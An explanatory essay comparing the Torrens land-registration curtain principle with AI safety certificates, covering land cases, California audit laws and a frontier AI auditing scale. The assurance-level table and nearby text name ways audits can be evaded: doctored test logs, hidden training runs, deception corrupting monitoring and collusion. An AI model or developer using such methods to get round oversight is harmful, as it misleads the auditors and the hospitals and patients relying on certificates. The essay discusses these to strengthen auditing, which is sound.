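# Conclusive certificates for AI: when to rely on a safety or capability certificate and when to open the evidence behind it

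## The curtain principle in land registration, and what an AI certificate is

Under the curtain principle in land law, a buyer may rely on the certificate of title from a state-guaranteed register of land ownership and need not read the older deeds behind it. The principle comes from the Torrens system of land registration, which began in South Australia in 1858 and is named after Robert Richard Torrens, the customs official and politician who campaigned for it. By 1870 the rest of Australia had adopted the system and New Zealand was following. Other countries have since adopted all or part of it.

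An AI developer may now give a hospital, an insurer or a regulator a certificate, which is a signed statement from an outside body that an AI system meets a safety standard, or that it can or can't do a particular thing. The recipient can accept the certificate as it stands or ask for the tests behind it. Lawyers have argued about the same choice in land registration, a simpler case, for more than 150 years.

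### From a chain of deeds to a register

Before the Torrens system, a seller in South Australia proved ownership the English way, by producing an unbroken series of deeds called the "chain of title". The Government of South Australia's *History of the Torrens system* describes the problems this caused in the young colony. Many early deeds were little more than receipts and gave neither the size nor the position of the land. Owners lost deeds, or left the colony and couldn't be traced, and sellers often refused to give up the originals. If a deed that nobody knew about turned up after the sale, the buyer could lose the land.

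Torrens collected such cases, and Croucher (2008), in *Delenda Est Carthago!*, retells several. In one, land in and around Adelaide had passed to its buyers through the assignees of a man who went insolvent in India. On a block of 134 acres worth £150, the buyers built a township worth £5,000. On other parts of the estate they put up a bishop's palace, a chapel, a schoolhouse and some good houses, for another £7,000 to £8,000. Then somebody questioned the title that the Indian insolvency court had given, and the Supreme Court of South Australia awarded the whole property to the insolvent man's heir. By Torrens's reckoning the heir recovered land worth about £1,600 and got some £12,000 of other people's buildings with it. (Torrens was campaigning and picked his examples to suit, but the mechanism is real enough: a defect several links up the chain ruins people who had no part in it.)

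His remedy was to have the state examine the deeds once and then retire them. The South Australia Registrar-General's *Registrar-General's Report*, printed in 1861, sets out the procedure:

1. The owner applied, with a diagram of the land and a sworn list of every mortgage, lease and right of way affecting it.
2. Solicitors appointed under the Act scrutinised the deeds, searched the old registry and reported to a board of commissioners.
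3. The board decided how widely to advertise the claim and how long to wait for objections. The registry also posted notice to the occupier and to earlier owners, as far as the deeds identified them.
4. Anyone with a rival claim could lodge a caveat, a formal objection, which halted the process until the objector withdrew it or the Supreme Court gave a direction.
5. If nobody objected in time, the registry issued a certificate of title in exchange for the deeds, stamped the deeds as cancelled, and put them in a labelled bag.

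Owners had registered 1,500 estates this way, at an average cost of about £3 and with an average wait of no more than two months.

After that, the earlier history of the title no longer mattered. On each sale the registry cancelled the seller's certificate and issued a new one, and the buyer held the land as if the Crown had granted it directly. Griggs (2001), in *In Personam, Garcia v NAB and the Torrens System*, quotes the Australian judge Sir Garfield Barwick's summary of the change: "not a system of registration of title but a system of title by registration". Griggs notes that most Australian jurisdictions continued to require a search through thirty years of deeds for land still outside the system.

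Torrens moved the checking of title documents to the registry, which has to evaluate every document before registering it. McCormack (1992), in *Torrens and Recording*, compares this with the ordinary American recording office, which stores copies of deeds without evaluating them. In America the evaluation waits until somebody searches the title, and the next buyer's searcher repeats it. McCormack thinks admirers of the Torrens system dwell on this repeated work and overlook the registry's steady work, some of which later events would have made unnecessary. A buyer who relies on the register without looking behind the curtain depends on someone having already checked the documents.

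### Mirror, curtain and insurance

The standard account of these ideas comes from Theodore Ruoff, an officer of the Land Registry in London who visited Australia in 1951 and published *An Englishman Looks at the Torrens System* in 1957. Ruoff held that the success of any local version of the system depends on how closely its law and administration follow three principles. Under the mirror principle, the register shows every right affecting the land, completely and correctly. Under the curtain principle, a buyer need not look behind the register at the documents that support it. Under the insurance principle, people who suffer a loss because the register is wrong, or because it is conclusive, receive compensation. The Government of South Australia's *Indefeasibility* still explains the system in nearly these words, with an Assurance Fund to provide the compensation.

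The register has never been a perfect mirror of title. The 1861 report already listed some gaps, including an omitted right of way, a wrongly described boundary and an earlier Crown grant of the same land. An Australian law teacher who reviewed Ruoff's book in 1959 pointed out that South Australia had almost immediately added to the cases in which an unregistered interest could bind a registered owner, and argued that what survived of the mirror brought more trouble than advantage. On this view, the curtain had become the essential feature of the system. A buyer got whatever title the register appeared to authorise, even when the seller's own title had been open to attack.

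In practice, the law protected buyers when the register was wrong about the past. This is slightly odd, because one might expect the curtain to depend on the mirror, so that people may stop looking once the register is accurate. The result is important for anyone who wants to borrow the idea.

The curtain principle could also bind a buyer who wanted to look behind the certificate. *Indefeasibility Re-examined* (1971), a paper on the Torrens case law, describes a 1920 Canadian appeal, *Creelman v Hudson Bay*. A buyer had agreed to buy land from a company and wanted to get out of the contract by showing that the company had no legal power to own land. The Privy Council, the London court that heard final appeals from much of the British Empire, refused to let the buyer try, because the company had an unchallenged certificate that every purchaser had to accept.

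### *Frazer v Walker*

The harshest well-known application of the principle is *Frazer v Walker* (1967), a New Zealand case that the Privy Council decided in December 1966. Alan and Flora Frazer were the registered owners of a farm of about ten acres near Auckland. They already owed £1,732 on its mortgage.

In 1961 Mrs Frazer, claiming to act for her husband as well as herself, arranged to borrow £3,000 from a couple named Radomski, with the farm as security. The Radomskis' solicitors drew up the mortgage. She collected it, signed her husband's name on it and took it to her own solicitors, where a clerk witnessed both that signature and her own. The Radomskis' solicitors received the document and the certificate of title, paid out the £3,000 (part of it to clear the old mortgage) and registered the new mortgage on July 21.

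Mrs Frazer defaulted, and the Radomskis used their power of sale as lenders to auction the farm to Douglas Walker in October 1962. He registered the transfer on November 29. Everyone accepted that the Radomskis and Mr Walker had acted in good faith and knew nothing of the forgery. France-Hudson's *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker* says that Mr Frazer apparently knew nothing of any of this until a bailiff arrived at the farm with a warrant for possession.

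Mr Walker sued for possession. Mr Frazer counterclaimed that the mortgage was void, that the sale under it was therefore void too, and that the registry should restore his name and his wife's. Mr Frazer lost in all three courts, for slightly different reasons. The trial court held that registration had given both the lenders and the buyer good title. The Court of Appeal relied only on Mr Walker's position as an innocent purchaser. The Privy Council held that the mortgage, once registered, was immune from Mr Frazer's claim despite the forged signature. His claim against the lenders therefore failed, and his claim against Mr Walker failed with it. The statute also separately barred any action to recover the land from Mr Walker.

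So Mr Walker kept the farm and Mr Frazer lost it. Armstrong (2007), in *A Comparative Analysis*, notes that Mr Frazer was entitled to compensation.

Lawyers call Mr Walker's protection indefeasible title, meaning that earlier defects cannot defeat a registered title except in listed cases, such as the holder's own fraud. The holder remains open to personal claims, so a registered owner who has signed a contract must still perform it.

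For decades before the case, judges had disagreed about how far the protection went. Under "deferred" indefeasibility, the Radomskis' mortgage could still have been challenged, because they had dealt with a forger and not with the registered owner, and only the next person to buy in good faith would have been safe. Under "immediate" indefeasibility, the forged mortgage became valid as soon as it was registered. The Privy Council chose the second. But the case note *Indefeasibility of Title* points out that it didn't have to, since by then the contest was between the old owner and a later buyer, who won on either theory. The case settled, or tried to settle, the position of someone who innocently brings a bad document to the registry, since there was little dispute about someone who buys afterwards in reliance on a clean register.

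A guaranteed register also does not require the old owner to lose the land. Armstrong thinks an English court applying the 2002 Act would probably have returned the farm to Mr Frazer, because he was still in occupation, and left Mr Walker to collect the compensation. New Zealand's Land Transfer Act 2017 now allows a court to reverse a registration if letting it stand would be "manifestly unjust", but forgery alone does not meet that test, and the court cannot reverse it if money would properly address the injustice. France-Hudson expects that Mr Walker would still win today, after much more expensive litigation. Neither man had done anything wrong, and the rule about looking behind the register in effect determined which of them got the farm and which got a claim for money.

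### Three weights a certificate can carry

The New Zealand statute made a certificate of title "conclusive evidence" of ownership unless the register showed otherwise. This is the strongest of three levels of evidential weight that the law can give a certificate. It helps to distinguish them, because people call a certificate "reliable" or "official" without saying which level they mean.

A **conclusive** certificate cannot be contradicted by other evidence on the point it certifies, even if a challenger has excellent proof that the certificate is wrong.

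A certificate that raises a **rebuttable presumption** settles a point until a challenger disproves it to a stated standard. Its main effect is to move the burden of proof onto the challenger. McCormack notes, for example, that recording a void deed in an American recording office does not normally make the deed effective, although it may raise a presumption that the deed is valid.

A court weighs a certificate that is **ordinary evidence** alongside the other evidence and gives it as much credit as it seems to deserve. The person relying on it still has to prove the case.

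Mr Frazer's claim depended on this choice. The trial court accepted that he had given his wife no authority to mortgage his share. If registration had raised only a presumption that the mortgage was valid, that finding would have rebutted it. If the certificate had been ordinary evidence, Mr Walker would have had to prove each link in his title, and one link was a forgery. He could keep the farm, even though the forgery was known, because the law made the register conclusive.

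A certificate of title is conclusive only about who holds which interest in which parcel of land, not about the condition of the buildings on it. Even a statute that uses the word "conclusive" may leave room for argument about its effect. *Indefeasibility Re-examined* records a long dispute over whether the "conclusive evidence" section was a main source of the owner's protection or merely allowed owners to prove title by producing their duplicate certificate instead of the register.

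The weight a court must give a certificate also differs from the trust a buyer chooses to put in it. A purchasing manager who files a certificate unread has made a private choice not to look behind the curtain. That choice may be sensible, but it gives the manager none of Mr Walker's protection if the certificate is wrong.

### AI certificates and the people they affect

From here on, an AI certificate means a signed statement by a third party that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a stated standard, or has or lacks a stated capability. The certifier is the body that examines the evidence and issues the statement. The relying party is whoever acts on it, such as a buyer deciding whether to sign a contract, an insurer setting a premium, a regulator deciding where to send inspectors, or a court deciding whether a company took proper care.

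Companies could already commission independent tests of their AI systems, as CIO Dive observes, but legislators have now started to define who may do the testing. On September 9, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two such laws. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs), the American legislative term for private bodies that assess AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date bars unregistered persons from conducting "covered" audits. The IVO framework is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to a press release on the California State Senate website. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them, arguing that California would be creating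 its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing.

Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed for compliance with state law. A company could pass such an audit because its procedures are in order, and the auditor might have spent little time on how the model behaves. It is reasonable to certify procedures, but a hospital may assume the certificate also covers the model's behavior.

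The parties in *Frazer v Walker* have fairly close counterparts in AI certification. Suppose a software vendor builds a product on another company's model and, in good faith, passes that company's doctored test logs to a certifier. The vendor is roughly in the position of the Radomskis, who innocently submitted a bad document. A hospital that buys the product after seeing the certificate is in Mr Walker's position.

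A patient whom the product injures is closer to Mr Frazer, having neither seen the certificate nor relied on it. A wrong certificate may have led the hospital to buy the product. If the law also made the certificate conclusive, the patient could have proof that the product was unsafe and be unable to use it in court. Mr Frazer at least had a statutory claim to compensation, which the patient would have only if somebody wrote rules to provide it.

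### Safety certificates and capability certificates

A safety certificate is a statement that a system, set up in a specified way and used for a specified purpose, keeps the risk of some harm below a specified level. A capability certificate is a statement about what a system can do, such as read chest X-rays to a specified accuracy, or can't do, such as break into a company network unaided.

An AI system's safety depends on how it is used as well as on what it can do. A very capable system may be safe in a particular use because, for example, a filter screens its outputs and a doctor signs off every result, while a weak one may be dangerous because a clinic trusts it with drug doses. A safety certificate therefore covers the model, its safeguards and its setting together, and may no longer apply if the buyer changes any of them. A capability certificate is less tied to the setting, but better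 tools or a more skilful user can still get more out of the same model.

Certifying that a system has an ability needs different evidence from certifying that it lacks one. A certifier can establish that a system has an ability by watching it perform the task. To certify that it lacks one, the certifier has to argue from failed attempts, and an attempt can fail because the tester was clumsy. The same company may also want a high score to show customers and a low one to show a regulator worried about misuse. Certificates that a system lacks an ability matter mostly as steps in a safety argument, because a system that cannot do a dangerous thing needs no safeguard against doing it.

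Official language tends not to make these distinctions. The California State Assembly's *SB 813*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes an "advanced safety standard" with criteria for a system's safety, efficacy, reliability, security and robustness. Efficacy is a matter of capability. Anyone holding a certificate for such a standard would want to know which of the five the certifier had tested.

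### How far the comparison goes

Applying the curtain principle to AI is an argument by analogy. It is not settled doctrine in AI policy, and *Frazer v Walker* is not authority for how a court should treat an AI certificate. The land cases are useful mainly because they raise questions such as who examined the evidence before it went behind the curtain, and who bears the loss if the examiner missed something.

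The comparison is weakest on what makes a certificate true. A certificate of title is true because registration itself confers ownership. Mr Walker owned the farm because the registry had entered his name. Certifying an AI system cannot make it behave as certified. If a certifier states that a system will not disclose patient records and it then does, a legislature could forbid anyone to contradict the certificate in court, but the records would still have been disclosed. The case for relying on an AI certificate without examining the evidence behind it therefore has to rest on how the certifier reached the conclusion and on what happens to people when that conclusion is wrong.

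## The conditions that make it safe not to look behind a certificate

A land buyer can ignore the old deeds because six things are true, or nearly true, of the registration system:

1. Registration creates the right that the register records.
2. The right stays the same until the register changes.
3. Every change to it has to pass through the registrar.
4. Wrong entries are rare, and one wrong entry usually has nothing to do with the next.
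5. Money can make good the loss from a wrong entry.
6. Somebody solvent, normally the state, has promised to pay that money.

The first three conditions keep the certificate true, and the other three limit the damage when the registry makes an entry it should not have made. All six are somewhat hard for AI certificates to meet, but much of the difficulty with the second and third comes from the difficulty with the first.

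### Creating a fact and reporting one

R. G. Patton, a Minneapolis examiner of titles, quotes a judge who explained that the Torrens system registers only the conclusion that somebody has title, not the evidence for it. An AI certificate looks similar, because the buyer receives a conclusion and the test results stay in the certifier's files.

But registering a title also makes the conclusion true, and *Breskvar v Wall*, which the High Court of Australia decided in December 1971, shows how far this goes. (Barwick's remark about "title by registration" comes from his judgment in the case. Hurrell (1972), in *Breskvar and Another v. Wall and Others*, notes that another of the judges traced the idea to Torrens himself.)

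Emilie and Franc Breskvar owned two acres at Acacia Ridge in Brisbane. In March 1968 they borrowed $1,200 from a man named Petrie. As security they gave him their certificate of title and a signed transfer with the buyer's name left blank, which made the transfer void under Queensland law. In September Petrie wrote in the name of his grandson, Wall, and on October 15 Wall became the registered owner. About two weeks later Petrie, acting for Wall, agreed to sell the land for $3,500 to Alban Pty Ltd, a company that knew nothing of the fraud. The Breskvars found out in December and lodged a caveat, which blocked Alban when it tried to register its transfer on January 9.

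The court held unanimously that Wall became the owner when his name went on the register, although the document that put it there was worthless and his own agent had completed it fraudulently. It rejected the Breskvars' plausible argument that the transfer to Wall was void, so he had never owned the land and had nothing to sell, and they had remained the owners.

Because of the fraud, the Breskvars could have taken the land back from Wall. Against Alban, though, they were now just people with an unregistered claim, and Alban had one too. Theirs was older, but the court preferred Alban's, since the Breskvars had given Petrie the means of putting Wall on the register. (They failed to recover their money from Petrie and Wall. When they then claimed on the state's assurance fund, a judge held that their six years for claiming had started in 1968, when they lost the land.)

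Teh (1974), writing on the decision in *Breskvar v. Wall*, separates two effects of registration that earlier judges had treated as one. Registration "vests" title, making the registered person the owner, and it may also make that title indefeasible. Wall became the owner, but his title was not indefeasible. Teh thinks the case is solid authority on vesting but much weaker on indefeasibility, because only two of the seven judges clearly supported immediate indefeasibility, and neither needed to do so to decide the case.

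Australian judges had not always accepted even the part about vesting. In *Clements v Ellis* (1934), Clements agreed to buy land on the basis that the seller would clear a mortgage held by Ellis. The man who was supposed to pay off the mortgage instead forged a discharge and lodged it at the registry with the transfer to Clements. The High Court split two against two, so an order restoring the mortgage to Clements's title stood. Both judges who decided against Clements thought that registering a void document could not by itself destroy an owner's registered right.

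On that older view, the register is only a report of who owns what, and it can be wrong. A buyer who relies on it takes a risk, and so has some reason to read the documents behind it. Hurrell thinks this defeats the purpose of registration, and asks what use a registered title is if a buyer must look beyond it to learn whether the owner can transfer the land.

An AI safety certificate can only work as those two judges thought the register worked. If a certifier mixes up two sets of test results and certifies the wrong diagnostic system, that system will keep missing the same tumours.

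This also changes what a relying party would find by looking behind the curtain. The void transfer in the registry's files did not show that Wall wasn't the owner, because ownership no longer depended on it. The test results behind an AI certificate are what connect the certificate to the system's behaviour. If it turns out that the certifier tested an old version, or used questions that the model had already seen in training, the relying party has lost its reason to believe the conclusion. (The conclusion might still be true, but only by luck.)

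A law that barred people from challenging a wrong AI certificate in court would give the certificate something like indefeasibility, but it would not make the system safe in the way that registration vests title to land. The holder would have protection without a safe system, which is the reverse of Wall's position, since Wall owned the land but had no protection against the Breskvars.

### Whether the certified fact stays put

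Ownership does not wear out. A flood, a new house or thirty years of neglect leaves the owner the same, and if nobody has made an entry since 1998, the 1998 entry is still good. Korven (2012), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, a thesis on the land titles Acts of the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, gives an example of how far a legislature may go to keep things this way. By 1978 the province did not recognise a claim based on long occupation unless it dated from before the original grant of the land. (Courts have not always been so strict. Korven describes a later case in which a family that had held some land for more than sixty years defeated people who had leased it from a descendant of the registered owner.)

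The facts in an AI certificate are not stable in this way. The developer may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, or rewrite the instructions the model receives with every request. The hospital may connect the system to its patient records, or start using it in a children's ward although the certifier tested it on adults.

A contract could require whoever makes these changes to report them. But the certified fact can also change when nobody has touched the system. Somebody may publish a trick for getting past its safety filter, which makes the unchanged system easier to misuse. A new scanner may produce slightly different images from the ones in the test. Freezing the software prevents neither problem, so even an honest and careful developer can't promise that a safety certificate will stay true.

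An AI certificate's age therefore matters in a way that a registered title's age does not. How quickly the certificate becomes outdated depends partly on events that neither the certifier nor the relying party can see.

### Whether every change passes through the certifier

A land registrar doesn't have to look for changes of ownership, because ownership mostly doesn't change without registration. Under Saskatchewan's 1906 Act, no document except a lease of three years or less could pass an interest in registered land until it was registered. If an owner signed a transfer and left it in a drawer, the buyer had no title. According to *A Methodology to Review Torrens Systems and Their Relevance to Changing Societies* (Wallace, 1999), the first distinguishing feature of a Torrens system is that a title in the full legal sense doesn't exist without registration.

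An update to an AI system takes effect when the developer installs it, whether or not anyone has told the certifier. The certifier therefore has to find out about updates, and may not deal directly with the people who know about them. For example, a software vendor that built its product on another company's model may not have heard that the model has changed.

The hospital's system would be closer to the land system if its machines were set to run only models whose digital fingerprints were on the certifier's list. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it will almost certainly change if anybody alters the contents.

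This works best if the hospital holds the file. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the hospital sees only the answers, and has to trust somebody else about which version produced them. The fingerprint of the model also leaves out the filters, instructions and databases around it, so those would need fingerprints too. And there is a cost, because an urgent security fix would have to wait for the certifier or go in uncertified. (Land registries have a similar weakness. The Breskvars' caveat arrived in the gap between Alban's purchase and its visit to the registry.)

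Even with a perfect register, a land buyer has to check that the seller is the person named on it. Wallace notes that all registration systems require this. *Gibbs v Messer*, an 1891 Privy Council case from Victoria, shows what can happen otherwise. A solicitor forged a transfer of his client's land to one "Hugh Cameron", who did not exist, and then borrowed a large sum on a forged mortgage while posing as Cameron's agent. The register did show Cameron as the owner. The lenders still lost their security, because they had dealt with a forger and not with a registered owner. (In *Frazer v Walker* the Privy Council confined the decision to fictitious owners. Teh finds that distinction irrational, since a living person commits the forgery either way.)

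A hospital could make the same mistake with a genuine AI certificate if the product it receives contains a different model from the one the certifier examined. The mistake may also be harder to catch, because two versions of a model can be difficult to tell apart by their answers, whereas the lenders could have asked to meet Mr Cameron.

### When the entry is wrong

The other three conditions may be harder to meet for AI than for land. A forged transfer of one farm is little evidence about the farm next door, but a flaw in a widely used model, or in a certifier's standard test, can make many certificates wrong at once. Money will buy most people another piece of land, though Wallace allows that a farm may have a sentimental value that money can't replace. No payment can undo a fatal overdose. The state usually backs a land register, although some American schemes failed because their funds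 could not meet the claims. A private certifier may have only its own capital and insurance to pay claims.

### Legal facts that an AI certificate can create

A good reply to the argument so far is that an AI certificate can create facts as well as report them, because legislatures and contracting parties can attach legal consequences to any document they like. A statute could forbid the sale of a diagnostic system until an approved body has certified it. A hospital could agree to accept and pay for a system as soon as the vendor hands over a certificate. A legislature could also give certified developers a defence to some claims.

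For these purposes the certificate works much like Wall's registration. Suppose that, under the statute, issuing the certificate is what makes the sale lawful. The vendor may then sell the system until the certificate is withdrawn, even if the certifier tested the wrong version or the model later drifts. Only the approved body can grant or cancel this permission, so a public list of current certificates would be a complete record of what vendors may sell. The first three conditions therefore hold, and a bank that wants to know whether the sale was lawful need only check the list.

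The result depends on the statute's wording. If the statute instead permits the sale of "safe" systems and treats a certificate as evidence of safety, the legality of the sale depends on how the system behaves, and the bank is again relying on a report. Contract wording matters in the same way. If the contract says "the buyer shall accept the system on delivery of the certificate", delivering the certificate is enough to oblige the buyer to accept. If it says "the buyer shall accept the system if it performs as certified", the parties can still dispute the system's performance.

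A conclusive certificate is useful when a dispute is about whether a sale was lawful or a payment was due. Many disputes are of this kind, and businesses will often prefer a definite answer to a long argument over test results. Land registration provides little more than such an answer. Ownership is a legal fact, so once the law has settled who the owner is, there is nothing more to discover about ownership.

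A certificate that makes an AI system lawful to sell leaves open whether the system is safe. The hospital presumably wanted both a lawful purchase and a system that would not harm its patients, but the certificate guarantees only that the purchase is lawful. An insurer that pays for injuries is in a similar position, since its losses depend on the injuries and not on the permission to sell. In the same way, a driving licence makes it lawful for its holder to drive, but some licence holders drive unsafely.

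So the reply succeeds only for a relying party asking about legal status, not for one asking about the machine itself, though both may hold the same certificate. The two questions are easy to confuse, particularly because the legislature probably required the certificate in the hope that permitted systems would be safe.

### What a land certificate leaves out

Land buyers seem to handle this distinction fairly easily. They know that a certificate of title doesn't cover the condition of the property, so a buyer who worries about the soil or the cellar sends somebody to look. According to an article in the RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, the register also omits many of the restrictions that government agencies place on landowners, such as building, pollution and environmental controls.

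The closest thing to an AI safety certificate in a land sale is therefore the surveyor's report on the building. Both record an expert's opinion of a physical thing on a particular date. Buyers routinely rely on these reports because they trust the surveyor or can sue for negligence, even though a report doesn't make the roof sound.

The curtain has exceptions even on questions of ownership. Korven, who has practised real estate law in Saskatchewan, argues that "indefeasibility of title" is a myth there. The phrase has never appeared in the main provisions of the province's land titles Acts, and neither have Ruoff's mirror, curtain and insurance principles. Korven also thinks Ruoff overstated the curtain from the beginning. Ruoff supported it with a passage from *Gibbs v Messer* about saving people the trouble and expense of going behind the register, but left out the next sentence, which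 limits the protection to those who buy in good faith and for value from a registered owner. Australian courts applied that limit. In *King v Smail* (1958), a judge in Victoria refused the protection to a woman who had received her husband's half of their land as a gift.

Saskatchewan has a long list of exceptions. Unpaid municipal taxes, residential tenancies, some easements and reservations in the original Crown grant bind an owner without appearing on the title. The title does not prove the parcel's boundaries or area. It also does not prove who owns the minerals underneath until the registry has certified them, and before then a buyer has to read the documents all the way back to the first grant. Korven writes that the curtain "remains half-open".

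"Myth" seems too strong, since Korven accepts that a Saskatchewan title is conclusive proof of who owns the surface of a parcel, which is most of what a house buyer wants to know. Korven's better argument concerns people who mistake the slogan for the law. ISC, which operates the registry, tells Saskatchewan buyers on its public page, *Benefits of the Torrens System*, that each title describes the exact dimensions and boundaries of the land, and guarantees that they are getting exactly what the title describes. But by Korven's account of the Act, an owner who loses money over a boundary can't claim compensation from the registry. Anybody who receives an AI certificate would likewise do well to read its terms before relying on promotional material about it.

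A couple named Knogler bought part of a lakefront lot at Candle Lake, as both they and the seller understood, but the transfer put the whole lot in their names. The Knoglers acted as if that settled the matter, and they ended up paying for a trial, an appeal and a return to the trial judge.

Academic lawyers in England have similar doubts about its Land Registration Act 2002. *Mistaken Registrations of Land* (2013) argues that "title by registration" has proved unworkable. It recommends a subtler scheme for cases in which the registry mistakenly records one person as owner of another's land and a third person then acquires that land. *Mistakes, mispleading and overreaching* (Dixon, 2022) accepts that the Act introduced title by registration, but finds few reported judgments on what this means in practice, and little consistency among them.

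The most useful exception for AI may be one that Saskatchewan introduced deliberately. Its registry staff used to read every mortgage before registering it, and a registered mortgage was then enforceable against third parties even if the document behind it was void. Korven remembers transactions taking up to six weeks in the summer of 2001. Under the newer Act, the staff no longer review these documents and most transactions go through in less than three days, but registering an invalid mortgage no longer makes it enforceable. A legislature could likewise give less legal force to an AI certificate that rests on a quick check.

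## Reading the certificate: what it covers and how much its evidence can show

Saskatchewan's legislature knew that the registry had stopped reading mortgages, so it could give them less legal force. A hospital that receives an AI certificate often doesn't know what the certifier did. It may get only a line in a vendor's brochure, such as this one for an invented product: "An independent laboratory has certified ChestReader as safe for clinical use."

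The hospital needs a certificate that shows whether the laboratory examined ChestReader for a year or spent an afternoon reading the vendor's privacy policy.

### What to check on the face of the certificate

Most of this takes no technical skill. The hospital can look for the answers to seven questions in the certificate and ask the vendor for any that are missing.

1. Which version did the certifier test, and with which safeguards? AI companies run many versions of a model at once, including previews, cheaper variants and ones adjusted for a single customer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits of the companies that build the most capable AI, warn that a finding about the best-behaved version can be correct and still mislead people about the rest. The certificate should also list the instructions, filters and tools that surrounded the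 model in the tests.
2. For which use? ChestReader may have passed with a radiologist reviewing every result, which is little evidence about a night shift when nobody does. Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm inside software that strings many actions together.
3. Against which risks? Brundage and colleagues use four groups: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with data and models, and harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence. A certificate about data theft doesn't cover missed tumours.
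4. Under which standard, which edition of it, and which of its parts?
5. What access did the certifier have? A certifier who could only type in questions and read the answers has seen much less than one who also read the company's incident records.
6. What did the certifier leave out? This includes anything the vendor declined to open, any earlier attempt that failed, and any fault that the vendor fixed before the certifier published.
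7. When does the certificate stop applying? An expiry date is the minimum. Brundage and colleagues think that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want each finding to carry the assumptions behind it and to lapse automatically when one of them fails.

A certificate that answered all seven might look like this:

> Between August 3 and August 28, 2026, we tested ChestReader 4.2, with the filter and instructions listed in Annex A, on adult chest X-rays that a radiologist later reviews. It met parts 2 and 5 of the standard (2026 edition), which cover missed findings and disclosure of patient data. We used the interface that customers use, and accepted the vendor's account of its training data without checking it. We did not test images of children or resistance to deliberate attack. We know of no earlier failed assessment. This certificate ends on February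 28, 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes anything in Annex A.

The hospital can now see that the certificate doesn't cover its children's ward, and that somebody should ask about the training data.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The fifth question, about access, is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for it, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on the company's word.

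| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months with one system, mostly from outside, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
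| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with partial access to the insides of key systems, samples of test logs, incident records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs; changes that undo earlier findings | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; collusion; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
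| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by separate teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor sends questions to several versions of a system and studies the answers. The company also lets the auditor read the model's written reasoning and switch off some filters, and it supplies an organisation chart and signed statements about how it trained the model. The auditor largely accepts those statements. In the paper's example of a conclusion at this level, the auditor reports three weeks of testing in which "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

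An AAL-2 auditor checks the company's claims against direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests, tests the model with all its safeguards removed, and compares the release checklists with what staff describe in interviews. Statistical patterns in the model's answers help to confirm that customers are getting the same model that the auditor examined. These checks should catch a company that reported only its good results, but probably not one with a second, undisclosed system, because the auditor still assumes that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively lying.

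An AAL-3 auditor has the run of the company for several years and keeps an account of what its computers are doing, so a large secret training run would be hard to hide. The authors think that a reader who expects the company to cheat at every opportunity would still refuse to rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high. AAL-4 is for that reader. It borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, and the authors suggest that the United States and China might need it to check each other's compliance with shared AI safety standards. (A hospital buying an X-ray reader can probably do without.)

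In January 2026 the authors judged that the best current audits reached AAL-1. Their survey, which ran to December 2025, found that most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users and produced one-off assessments. They count among the first AAL-1 audits a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of a report by the AI company Anthropic on the risk that its models would commit sabotage. They expected AAL-2 to become practical in early to mid-2026, given some investment. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if much larger investments began soon. A relying party should therefore be suspicious of any present-day certificate that claims to rule out deception by the company.

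An AAL reflects how sure an auditor can be of its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be very sure, at AAL-3, that a company's safeguards are terrible. The lists of what each level can detect are the authors' expectations, reasoned from the access involved, not measured detection rates. They seem sensible, but an audit at a level that "can detect negligence" may still miss it.

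The scale also suits companies that train models better than companies that buy from them. If ChestReader's vendor rents its model from a developer, it can give an auditor full access to its own software and records but not to the inside of the model. The certificate might then be based on AAL-2 evidence about the vendor but only AAL-1 evidence, or less, about the part that reads the X-rays, and a single grade on the front page would hide this difference.

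### A commercial scheme: SOC 2 with AIUC-1

Certificates on sale today don't come with an AAL, so a buyer has to work out from the scheme's own terms what evidence supports them. For example, on October 19, 2026, the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents, announced a joint certification. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a payment or changing a file, as well as answering questions. The partners call the certification the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines two existing assessments, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*).

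In a SOC 2 examination, an accountant reports on a company's controls over its information systems. A comment letter to the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, lists the subjects as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The accountant might check who can open patient files, or whether the company would notice an intruder. Buyers often confuse the two types of report. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months.

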